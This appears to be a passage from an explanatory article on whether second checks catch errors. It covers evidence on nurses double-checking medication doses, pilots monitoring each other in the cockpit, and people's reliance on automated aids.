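For another 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check. They double-checked 416 of these doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 for those, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from fewer wrong-dose errors. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if the effect is real, even a primed check can help.

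One plausible explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check often has a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something specific to look at. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, which would make the checks look more effective than they are. They may also ask mainly about difficult doses, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which bias was larger.

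Voluntary and mandatory checks by nurses may have been about equally useful. The confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap widely, and a rough calculation from them gives a *p*-value of about 0.3 for the difference, so the data don't show that only voluntary checks work.

A double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. Westbrook's team estimated that this added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and cost 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. If voluntary checks did prevent eight errors per 100 doses, each prevented error took about 80 minutes of the second nurse's time. That could be worthwhile to prevent a tenfold overdose of morphine, but not to prevent a slightly wrong amount of skin cream.

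### Other studies on the wards

Earlier research had been inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, including Westbrook, found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. One of the three measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Another was a simulation trial, which the review counted as showing no significant association between double-checking and errors. The third, by Härkänen and colleagues in Finland, found fewer errors with double-checks.

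In the Finnish study, observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses to 122 adults. The nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were less than half the odds in the rest (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). This is the best ward evidence in favour of double-checking, but it shares a weakness with the Sydney study, which is that doses were not randomly assigned to one or two nurses. Researchers also disagree about how the study described the checks. Koyama and colleagues wrote that it described them as independent, while Westbrook's team wrote that it did not define double-checking.

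None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. A study that did would have to be very large, because Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only about 1% to 4% of errors in giving medicines cause harm. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm. This lack of evidence does not show that double-checking is ineffective.

### A children's intensive care unit that dropped the rule

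A more direct approach is to remove the requirement and see what happens. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes how a children's hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, did this in its intensive care unit. Over five years, the hospital had run at least four projects to get nurses to follow the independent double-check policy more closely, but error rates had not changed appreciably. After another medication error in 2019, a team including a specialist in human factors (the study of how people interact with their work and tools) began to ask whether the policy was worth having.

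The hospital's computers enforced the policy. When a nurse scanned a medicine on the list, the screen locked until a second nurse signed. Finding one took 7.5 minutes on average (range 2 to 32), while the child waited and the first nurse could not use the computer. Documenting the check then took another 5 to 9 minutes. The hospital switched to single checks for most of the listed medicines, but not for chemotherapy or intravenous nutrition. Nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. Time spent looking for a second nurse fell by 95%.

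Konwinski and colleagues first reported that the error rate for medicines on the list fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the year after the change. Their full analysis, published in 2024, covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. According to the summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), double-checks did not reduce medication errors, length of stay or deaths. The difference in reported errors was not statistically significant, so the earlier fall is no reason to think that single checks are safer.

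The result is reassuring for hospitals that want to make the same change, but the analysis relied on errors that staff had reported. This is a serious weakness because staff can't report a wrong dose that nobody noticed. Double-checks could therefore prevent harm by catching errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, without lowering the number of reports. The first year of single checks also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the unit's patients and workload.

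Konwinski and colleagues blame social loafing for the failure of double-checks, and argue that the first nurse is more likely to make a mistake when a second nurse is present. They did not measure either nurse's effort, so their data cannot show this. Patient Safety Solutions suggests a simpler explanation, which is that barcode scanners and computers now do much of what a second nurse used to do. A scanner compares the drug and the patient with the prescription, and a computer usually calculates the dose better than a person does.

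Scanners can miss a mistake in the order itself, though. Patient Safety Solutions gives the example of a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed that the drug, dose and patient matched the order. After giving the injection, the nurse realised that the dose was too high for that patient, tested his blood sugar and treated him. A second nurse who only compared the syringe with the prescription would also have approved the dose, because that check relied on the same wrong order.

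### Why nurses skip or shorten checks

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, ten of which looked at why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. Many of the reasons are practical. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% cited interruptions as a barrier, 83% cited staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked 97% of designated medicines while preparing them, when colleagues were nearby, but 80% at the bedside.

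Nurses were also more likely to check when they had less confidence in a colleague, and junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Both habits make a senior nurse's rare mistake especially likely to be missed.

Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses carried out 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but made an independent second calculation of the dose in only 30% of cases. A hospital that looked only for two signatures could therefore have recorded high compliance while nurses usually skipped the step that takes the most thought.

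There is also some direct evidence that nurses rely on each other. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these nurses, 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Only 15% said that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said that some of their colleagues did. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because many nurses could have the same careless colleague in mind. The survey also found that 66% were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double-check, because they took the requirement to mean that the drug was dangerous. For these nurses, the rule may serve as a warning and could make the first check better rather than worse.

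Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of remedies, which included training with visual reminders, regular feedback and barcode systems that let managers audit the checks. Some remedies made nurses more likely to double-check, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues favour redesigning the work so that nurses have a colleague available and a quiet place to check. This seems more promising than another reminder to follow the policy, since the Sydney hospital already had a detailed policy with a flow chart.

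### The dispute over mandatory checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, is the main defender of double-checks. In June 2019, ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* argued that double-checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them for a few high-risk tasks and nurses perform them properly. ISMP reasoned that a check could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%, since studies had found that independent checks can detect up to 95% of errors.

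The multiplication is correct, but the 95% comes from studies of pharmacies, including one in which researchers planted errors in medicine carts and sample orders. ISMP's own table contains much lower figures for nurses. In one simulation, second nurses using a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% if the checklist specifically told them to verify the patient's identity. At those rates, a 10% error rate would fall to 8.5% or 2%. The pharmacy studies show that a second check can be very good, and the difference between the two checklists suggests that precise instructions matter a great deal.

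In September 2019, ISMP replied to Koyama and colleagues' review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP accepted that most of the research was poor, but objected that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double-checking. The review's figures don't support this. In one of the seven, a hospital recorded four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking, a difference too small to be evidence for either method. In another, at 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient under double-checking, compared with 16 of 23 under single-checking.

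ISMP makes a stronger case that hospitals often put double-checks in the wrong place. In its example, a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose depends on their body surface area. The prescriber calculates the area, the electronic record recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists check it, but nobody may be checking whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Moving one check from the calculation to the date would probably catch more errors than adding another check of the calculation. ISMP prefers barcode scanning for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and would keep a second nurse for tasks such as programming an infusion pump.

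There is little evidence on whether selective checking works better than checking everything. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. This is weak evidence against ISMP's advice, because units with no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, and checking some drugs seems unlikely to be worse than checking none. The units that checked selectively more likely introduced those checks after noticing many errors with dangerous drugs, or kept better records.

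ISMP's other condition, that nurses check independently, may be impossible to meet in full. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as comparing information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription. A nurse has to read one first, which creates an expectation about the other. But two nurses can calculate a dose independently and then compare answers. If Pfeiffer and colleagues are right, hospitals should insist on independence for calculations but not for every check. That policy could still change practice, because nurses at the British hospital seldom made independent calculations.

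Westbrook would rather let nurses decide when they need a second check, and has formed a coalition of Australian children's hospitals, policymakers and others to help remove mandatory checks. Westbrook and ISMP both want far fewer checks, but they differ over whether the hospital or the nurse should choose which remain. Nurses can ask for a check when they have a doubt that no policy could foresee, but they won't ask if they have confidently misread a label. They may also ask in the wrong cases. Inexperienced nurses in Sydney were the most likely to ask, yet *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a simulation trial, found that independent checks helped only experienced nurses. Leaving the decision entirely to the nurse therefore seems premature for the most dangerous medicines.

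### The British plan to reduce double-checking

Researchers in Britain are preparing to test what happens when hospitals deliberately remove double-checks. Their programme, SaSI-MEDs, has a £2.29 million grant from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, according to NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study*. The savings could be large, since double-checking costs the National Health Service (NHS) an estimated £412 million to £1.28 billion a year, according to ISRCTN (2026), a registry of clinical studies.

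The programme includes a study in which observers record how nurses double-check medicines in three NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. According to the Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs* summary, they will record both the errors that double-checks catch and those that occur despite them. This could supply the conditional miss rate that the Sydney study lacks, if the researchers exclude errors that arose after the check.

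The next stage is a feasibility study called SAM-I, planned to run for 12 months from September 2026 in six clinical services. Hospitals will change their policies, train staff and appoint people on each ward to support single-checking. Observers will count errors in doses that required a double-check under the old policy, both before the change and eight to ten months after it. They will also measure delays to urgent medicines, which double-checks may cause. The study has no randomised comparison group and is mainly meant to test whether a larger trial is practical.

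Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, who are part of the programme, describe the later trial as a cluster waitlist trial, in which whole groups of staff or wards make the change at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The trial is meant to test whether fewer double-checks save money without increasing harm to patients. Halligan and colleagues write that an earlier systematic review found no reduction in harm from double-checking. But Koyama and colleagues found no study that measured harm, so the trial would fill a gap in the evidence.

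Halligan and colleagues also expect some nurses to be anxious about losing the second check. They mention newly qualified and internationally trained nurses, and nurses from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents. A colleague's signature gives these nurses some protection from blame, even if it does little to protect the patient. Hospitals that remove double-checks may therefore need to change how they treat nurses who make mistakes, or nurses will have good reason to keep asking for the signature.

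## Randomised trials of nurse double-checking

On the Sydney wards, nurses partly decided which doses to double-check, so differences in how careful the nurses were or how easy the doses were could have distorted the comparison. A randomised trial avoids this by leaving the choice to chance. In a simulated ward, researchers can also plant a known number of errors and calculate what share the nurses miss, which researchers on real wards can only guess.

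### A wrong dose and a wrong vial

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of American nurses from emergency departments and intensive care units. Each pair treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to give either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or the sedative midazolam, which needed only one. They planted two errors, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug, and watched whether the nurses caught them.

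| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double-check | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

Every double-checking pair caught the wrong vial, as did about half of the nurses who checked alone. Later accounts sometimes quote only the wrong-dose result, which wrongly suggests that most nurses missed the planted errors whatever the procedure.

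Both estimates are very imprecise. The 33% is 7 of 21 pairs and the 9% is 2 of 22, a difference that is compatible with no effect. The wrong-vial result seems to come from even fewer pairs, because its odds ratio and interval match counts of 11 of 11 and 7 of 13. If those counts are right, an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

A likely reason for the gap between the two errors is that they called for different kinds of checking. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that the wrong dose was an error in the prescription. Comparing the syringe with the prescription could not reveal it, so a nurse had to work out what a patient of that weight should receive. A nurse could catch the wrong vial just by comparing its label with the prescription. A second nurse who repeats that comparison can make it almost foolproof, but adds little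 protection against a wrong prescription if neither nurse asks whether it makes sense.

The pairs also did better than independence would predict. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent nurses should catch 17%, but the pairs caught 33%. For the wrong vial, the prediction is 79%, and the pairs caught 100%. However, the groups gave different drugs, so these results don't establish that two nurses are better than two independent checks. Koyama and colleagues note that nurses may take more care with insulin than with midazolam whatever the policy requires. The planted errors may also have been easier to notice with insulin. On the other hand, four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

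The simulation also showed that a double-check can fail even when one nurse notices the error. In some pairs, according to ISMP, an inexperienced nurse suspected an error, but a more experienced second nurse talked them out of acting on it. A nurse working alone might have stopped. Calculations of the chance that both nurses miss an error leave out this kind of failure.

### Smaller and older trials

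*Medication errors in children* (Alsulami, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, reports a simulation in which 21 nurses from a British children's hospital prepared and gave medicines to dummy patients, both alone and with another nurse. The scenarios contained problems such as prescribing errors and drugs that the patient should not have. Nurses working alone dealt with 49 of 76 problems (64%), and pairs dealt with 37 of 42 (88%). Two independent checks that each caught 64% would together catch 87%, so the pairs apparently got the full benefit of a second checker. But the pairs faced only 42 problems, so their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. At the lower end, the second nurse would have missed about 70% of what the first had missed.

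Nurses also made mistakes during the simulation that the researchers had not planted, four when working alone and one when working in pairs. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with a second nurse catching such mistakes. Giving the medicines took about as long with two nurses as with one, so pairs used about twice as much nursing time.

Researchers have also randomised double-checking on real wards, with less informative results. Koyama and colleagues describe a trial by Kruse, published in 1992, in which three Australian wards for elderly patients followed different sequences of single- and double-checking over 46 weeks. Nurses gave 129,234 doses of tablets, inhaled drugs and creams. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double-checks, which is 29% lower.

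That evidence is weaker than it sounds. On the Sydney wards, observers found 37 errors per 100 single-checked doses, even among creams, vitamins and other low-risk medicines. The patients and definitions differed, but a hundredfold gap between the two error rates is hard to explain unless the Australian trial, which relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, missed nearly all the errors. Double-checking would then look effective if it merely changed which errors staff recorded. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, including the one that double-checked throughout, perhaps because the nurses knew they were in a study.

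A 2016 trial by Modic covered 5,238 insulin injections given to 266 patients in a large American hospital. The researchers randomly assigned five units either to double-check insulin or to continue without a required check. The odds of an error were 28% lower with double-checking, but after the researchers accounted for each nurse giving many injections, the reduction was 15% and no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.59 to 1.21). Even that reduction may be due to how errors were counted. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, whereas reviewers searched the records for errors made with single checks. People report fewer errors than reviewers find, so this method favoured double-checking.

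### The 2026 trial

In March 2026 Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues published a larger simulation trial, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, so the same nurses could be compared under both procedures. The researchers randomised the order of the procedures and the sets of medicines so that neither procedure would systematically involve easier medicines or come when the nurses were tired.

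The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error. They caught 66.3% with single checks (interval 60.9% to 71.4%) and 77.7% with independent double-checks (72.9% to 81.9%). After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double-checks (ratio 1.11, interval 1.01 to 1.21).

The errors that get through matter more to a patient. Pairs missed 22.3% of planted errors and single checkers missed 33.7%, so double-checking removed about a third of the misses. The adjusted figure would imply a smaller reduction, of about a fifth. Either is a substantial benefit, but double-checking added considerable time, about five minutes for each set of medicines (interval 2.1 to 7.8).

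The benefit depended on experience. The last column below gives the detection rate two independent checkers would reach together if each did as well as a nurse checking alone.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Predicted for two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

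The prediction for all nurses is that two independent checkers would both miss 11.4% of errors (the single-nurse miss rate of 33.7%, squared) and so catch 88.6%. On average, the second nurse provided about half the improvement that full independence would have brought. Experienced nurses got more than four-fifths of that improvement, and chance could account for the shortfall. Early-career nurses got no improvement, which chance can't easily explain. Even if their true detection rate when working alone was at the bottom of its interval (63.6%), two independent checkers would have caught 87% of the errors, well above the upper limit of 75.4% for the double-checks.

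Some early-career nurses may have worked with an experienced partner. The prediction for such a pair would be 90.1%, so mixed pairs don't explain the shortfall either.

### Hard errors or less careful nurses

The nurses checked separately, but their misses were not necessarily statistically independent. If half of the planted errors were obvious enough that every nurse caught them, and each nurse missed two-thirds of the others, each nurse would miss about 33% of all errors. Two nurses working separately and with full effort would both miss about 22%. These are almost exactly the rates for the trial as a whole, so varying difficulty could explain the entire average shortfall without any diffusion of responsibility.

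Variation this large is quite plausible. In the sepsis simulation, single checkers caught the wrong vial six times as often as the wrong dose. ISMP distinguishes endogenous errors, which arise within one person, such as an arithmetic slip, from exogenous errors, which come from outside conditions, such as a confusing label. A second nurse will rarely make the same arithmetic slip but will read the same confusing label. Planted errors resemble exogenous ones because the researchers presented both nurses with the same error. The trial may therefore understate how well a second nurse catches the first nurse's random slips.

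Hard errors alone can't make a pair catch fewer errors than one nurse. If both nurses check as well as they would alone, the second nurse at worst adds nothing. Yet early-career nurses caught fewer errors in pairs (67.0%) than alone (73.0%). Chance could account for the drop, which almost disappears after adjustment (ratio 0.98, interval 0.86 to 1.11). If the drop is real, either nurses checked less well when they had a partner, or one of them noticed an error and the pair let it through.

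The researchers looked for such a decline by comparing each nurse's performance alone with the same nurse's performance as first checker in a double-check. This is a better test than comparing pairs with single nurses, because the first checker has the same task as a nurse working alone, and comparing nurses with themselves removes lasting differences in skill. Errors that are hard to detect should lower both detection rates equally, provided that the randomised medicine sets were similar. The remaining difference is the effect of knowing that a colleague will check too.

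Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers in a pair. They caught 73.0% of errors alone, which implies that first checkers caught about 58%. Pairs caught 67.0%, so the second nurses would have found only about a fifth of the errors that the first had missed, a conditional miss rate of nearly 80%. This estimate is rough because the published comparison may include statistical adjustments that the raw percentages do not.

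Westbrook writes that nurses of all levels were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This must refer to individual nurses, because the pairs together caught more errors. First checkers would then have caught about 60% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone. We can use this difference to estimate how much of the average shortfall of 11 percentage points came from less careful checking.

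If only the first checkers did worse, and the two nurses' misses were otherwise independent, pairs would have caught 86.4% of errors, which explains about two points of the 11-point shortfall. If second checkers declined by the same amount, pairs would have caught 83.8%, which explains about five. To explain all 11, second checkers would need to have caught only 45% of errors, compared with 66.3% alone. That is possible, since they knew a colleague had already looked, but the comparison covered only first checkers. Loafing could therefore explain anywhere from a small part of the shortfall to all of it.

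A better estimate would need the rate at which single checkers missed each planted error. Squaring each of these rates and averaging the results gives the rate at which two nurses would both miss an error if their misses were linked only because some errors are harder to spot than others. A higher observed rate would suggest that the nurses influenced each other or tried less hard.

It is also unclear whether first checkers did worse because they made less effort. The researchers defined social loafing as reduced individual performance in pairs, which is easier to measure than effort. In the Berlin experiment, students working with a robot inspector reported as much effort as those working alone but missed more defects. Nurses might do worse as first checkers because the procedure is unfamiliar, which is likely given that hardly any double-checks on the Sydney wards were independent, or because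 a nearby colleague distracts them. Diffusion of responsibility is probably part of the explanation, since similar declines appear in laboratory tasks, but the trial does not isolate it from these other causes.

### Why experience might matter

The difference between experienced and early-career nurses deserves some trust, although subgroup differences often turn out to be flukes. The adjusted detection ratio was 1.26 for experienced nurses (interval 1.11 to 1.44) and 0.98 for early-career nurses. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for the difference, but it treats the groups as independent even though they took part in the same simulations. The five-year cutoff between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary, and another trial would need to find the same pattern before hospitals wrote different rules for each group.

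The experienced nurses gained as much as they did from pairing partly because they did poorly alone. They caught 63.2% of errors by themselves, compared with 73.0% for early-career nurses, a difference Westbrook describes as significant. If the experienced nurses had also caught 73.0% alone, and still caught 82.5% in pairs, their gain would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 19.

It is unclear why experienced nurses did worse alone. They may have checked familiar medicines from habit, while newer nurses read each order closely. A formal double-check could break that habit by making an experienced nurse go through every step. If so, some of the benefit would come from the procedure itself, and a hospital could perhaps get it by having one nurse follow the same steps alone. A trial with a structured single check could test this.

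Early-career nurses may relax when they have a partner, particularly if they assume that the partner knows more. They may also hesitate to raise a doubt, or give way when the partner disagrees, as in some pairs in the sepsis simulation. Individual feedback might help a nurse who relaxes, but a nurse who gives way needs a rule that either person can stop the injection.

### From the simulation to the ward

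Westbrook's team concluded that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy, and favoured better single-checking and support for nurses' clinical judgement. This conclusion is more sceptical than the average result alone would suggest. It is a reasonable argument against requiring every nurse to double-check everything, since early-career nurses gained nothing measurable and the extra minutes could go to other patients. But independent double-checks caught more errors than ordinary single checks in the trial, which did not test any programme to improve single-checking. The proposed alternative has yet to be shown to do as well.

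Westbrook later called double-checking "ineffective". The trial's own figures show that this is wrong for independent double-checks by experienced nurses. It is easier to defend for checks on wards, where nurses usually tell each other what they are checking. The strongest experimental support for double-checking is for independent checks, which nurses seldom use and which nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said were not feasible on a busy ward.

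The trial also does not show how much the independence itself helped, because it compared independent double-checks with single checks and had no group that made primed double-checks. Experienced pairs who talked throughout might have done nearly as well, or much worse. Results from the rail-control experiment supported checking separately, but its participants were not nurses giving medicines.

The benefit could be larger or smaller in a hospital. The nurses knew that researchers were observing them, which probably made them more careful and less likely to loaf. They also found about 40 errors per 100 doses, far more than nurses catch on a real ward, and finding errors gave them good reason to keep looking. After months in which almost every syringe seems correct, two ward nurses might both check less closely. The second nurse could then contribute less by relying more on the first, or contribute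 more because a tired nurse working alone would miss many errors.

*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for the British programme to reduce double-checking, makes single-checking the default but encourages "supported single checks" for newly qualified nurses and temporary staff. The nurse prepares and checks the medicine alone, and asks a colleague about one specific element, such as a complex calculation. This compromise might suit early-career nurses. It leaves no doubt about who is responsible for the whole check, and it gives the colleague a definite question to answer. It won't help with an error that the nurse doesn't suspect, and it may prime the colleague if the nurse suggests an answer when asking. The programme's later trial will need to test whether supported single checks are safe enough on real wards.

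## Airline pilots monitoring each other

Airline pilots are supposed to check each other throughout a flight, whereas nurses do so at set steps. The flying pilot controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The monitoring pilot tracks the aircraft's position, speed and systems, as well as the flying pilot's actions. The captain is always in command, but captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so each regularly checks the other's work.

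Checklists add a more formal check. A pilot typically first sets a series of switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. The monitoring pilot then reads out the most important items from a card or screen. For each one, the flying pilot looks at the item and gives a standard answer, and the monitoring pilot looks at it too. Each of these items should therefore be looked at three times, once during the flow and twice during the checklist. But the same two people do all of this within a short time, and both expect to find the switch set correctly.

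### One wrong setting on a Helios flight

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague. Maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressurisation on manual, and the pilots missed this in their preflight procedures, on the checklist before engine start and on the checklist after take-off. When a horn warned of low cabin pressure, they apparently mistook it for a different warning with the same sound. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and the plane flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

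Nobody knows how carefully the Helios pilots looked at the panel, but a similar lapse on an uneventful flight suggests that a normal crew can miss such a setting repeatedly. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an airline where the first officer had to switch the pressurisation to flight mode after engine start on a few of the 737s. On one of these aircraft the first officer forgot, perhaps out of habit from flying the more common type. Neither pilot noticed on the next two checklists, although both checklists covered that panel.

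### Sixty flights watched from the jumpseat

Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, saw that lapse from a spare seat in the cockpit. Between 2005 and 2008, he observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines for a NASA study. He noted every departure from written procedures he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. The crews caught or discussed only 18% of them.

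| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures (operating the aircraft) | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

The 18% includes deviations caught by anyone. The other pilot caught 63% of these, or about 11% of all deviations. The pilot who had deviated, air traffic controllers, and others caught the rest.

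Pilots were much better at catching deviations with visible effects. They corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries on the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 wrong system settings. But when a pilot skipped a required verification, such as confirming a new altitude the other had entered, someone caught the omission in only one of 113 cases. If the altitude is right, skipping the verification has no noticeable effect. Dismukes and Berman point out that pilots can therefore let their checking habits slip without realising it. The other pilot may assume a second check is still happening.

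In 48 cases, pilots skipped the flow and set the switches while reading the checklist, so they looked at the switches once instead of twice. Dismukes and Berman think some crews did this to save time, but the checklist's design could also encourage it. One airline's checklist repeated almost every item in the flow, so doing both may have seemed pointless.

In another 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without properly verifying it. One captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On". Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". A pilot who has found a switch in the right position hundreds of times expects it to be there, and can see it there even when it isn't. The same expectation can mislead the second pilot. On another flight, a first officer pointed at each switch while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to its actual position.

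These observations show that the second check often fails in ordinary work. They don't show that pilots check less because they have a colleague, since every flight had two pilots and there were no solo flights for comparison. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same deviations. He was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything, and he could not count errors that neither he nor the pilots noticed.

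### How much the missed deviations mattered

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 2% led to further errors, and 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or heading. Pilots probably deviated in well below 1% of the opportunities to do so, since one airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses.

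Many of the monitoring deviations were trivial, but the most common kind explains little of the low catch rate. In these cases, a pilot failed to call out that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, or did so only after an automatic chime. A pilot who is listening to a controller at that moment may be right to delay the callout. Excluding all 211 late or omitted callouts raises the share of deviations caught only from 18% to 22%.

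Dismukes and Berman cite two other studies with higher rates. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier study of airline flights, and detected and managed 63% in a simulator study. Dismukes and Berman attribute part of the difference to their decision to record even very minor deviations. Their 35% rate for primary procedures is a better guide to how often crews catch mistakes in operating the aircraft, while the 6% rate for monitoring shows how rarely crews restore a check that has lapsed.

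Some of the uncaught deviations were serious. On 11 flights, the approach to the runway was unstabilised, which means the aircraft's speed, path or configuration was outside the airline's limits. Two crews corrected this before the final permitted height and one abandoned the landing, as the rules required. The other eight crews continued their approaches, and monitoring pilots omitted callouts that should have prompted them to abandon the landing. All eight aircraft were stable before they landed, five of them by 500 feet, so the airlines' limit of 1,000 feet may be stricter than necessary. But one did not become stable until 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. Dismukes and Berman worry that pilots who repeatedly land safely after such approaches learn to take the same risk at a shorter runway.

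The catch rate also leaves out the other safeguards around the crew. If both pilots fail to watch the aircraft level off, the autopilot will usually still level it off correctly. If it doesn't, a controller may notice, and there is also a collision-warning system. The low accident rate of airlines therefore partly reflects how rarely these safeguards fail at the same time as the pilots, and doesn't show that pilots monitor each other well.

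### Rank and the reluctance to challenge

Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those that captains made. The check was therefore weaker when the more senior pilot was flying. Captains and first officers deviated about equally often, so fewer errors by captains did not compensate for the weaker check.

When a first officer said nothing about a captain's error, Berman could not tell whether the first officer had missed it or had noticed it and stayed silent. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator experiments in which captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers used hints. First officers were also less likely to challenge a captain when the error was embarrassing. Pilots of both ranks most often said they had stayed silent because the error seemed too minor to mention. The next most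 common reason was that they hadn't noticed it.

Diffusion of responsibility may add to this reluctance. A first officer can assume that an experienced captain has already seen the problem, and speaking up could make the rest of the flight awkward. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the first officer would then have more to lose by acting. Some inexperienced nurses in the sepsis simulation may have deferred to senior colleagues for similar reasons.

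Deference may not explain everything, because in the NASA data, first officers who were flying caught about as large a share of the captain's monitoring deviations as flying captains caught of the first officer's. But both shares were below 10%, probably because the flying pilot was busy, so rank could have made little difference.

Accident and incident records are consistent with the cockpit observations. According to *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis from City, University of London, most serious events in commercial aviation between 2000 and 2020 happened while the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Researchers had described the same pattern in the 1990s. This majority alone is weak evidence, however, because captains may fly more often than first officers, especially in bad weather. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights in the NASA sample.

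Familiarity seems to help crews. Crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots learn to coordinate and become more comfortable challenging each other as they fly together. If so, pairing strangers to make their checks more independent could do more harm than good in a cockpit, because the check works only if the second pilot speaks up.

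### When an automated aid stays silent

Both pilots also rely on the aircraft's automation. Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when an automated aid misses something, in NASA-funded experiments. *Automation* describes how 80 students each operated a simple flight simulation alone. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

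The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. The six events were therefore not simply hard for everyone to notice, an explanation that was difficult to rule out in the nursing trial.

The result is close to a direct measurement of dependence. The aid had missed all six events, so the students' 41% miss rate is conditional on the aid's failure. Without the aid, the miss rate was 3%. The NRC handbook's formula then gives an *a* of about 0.4, between moderate and high dependence. The students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%.

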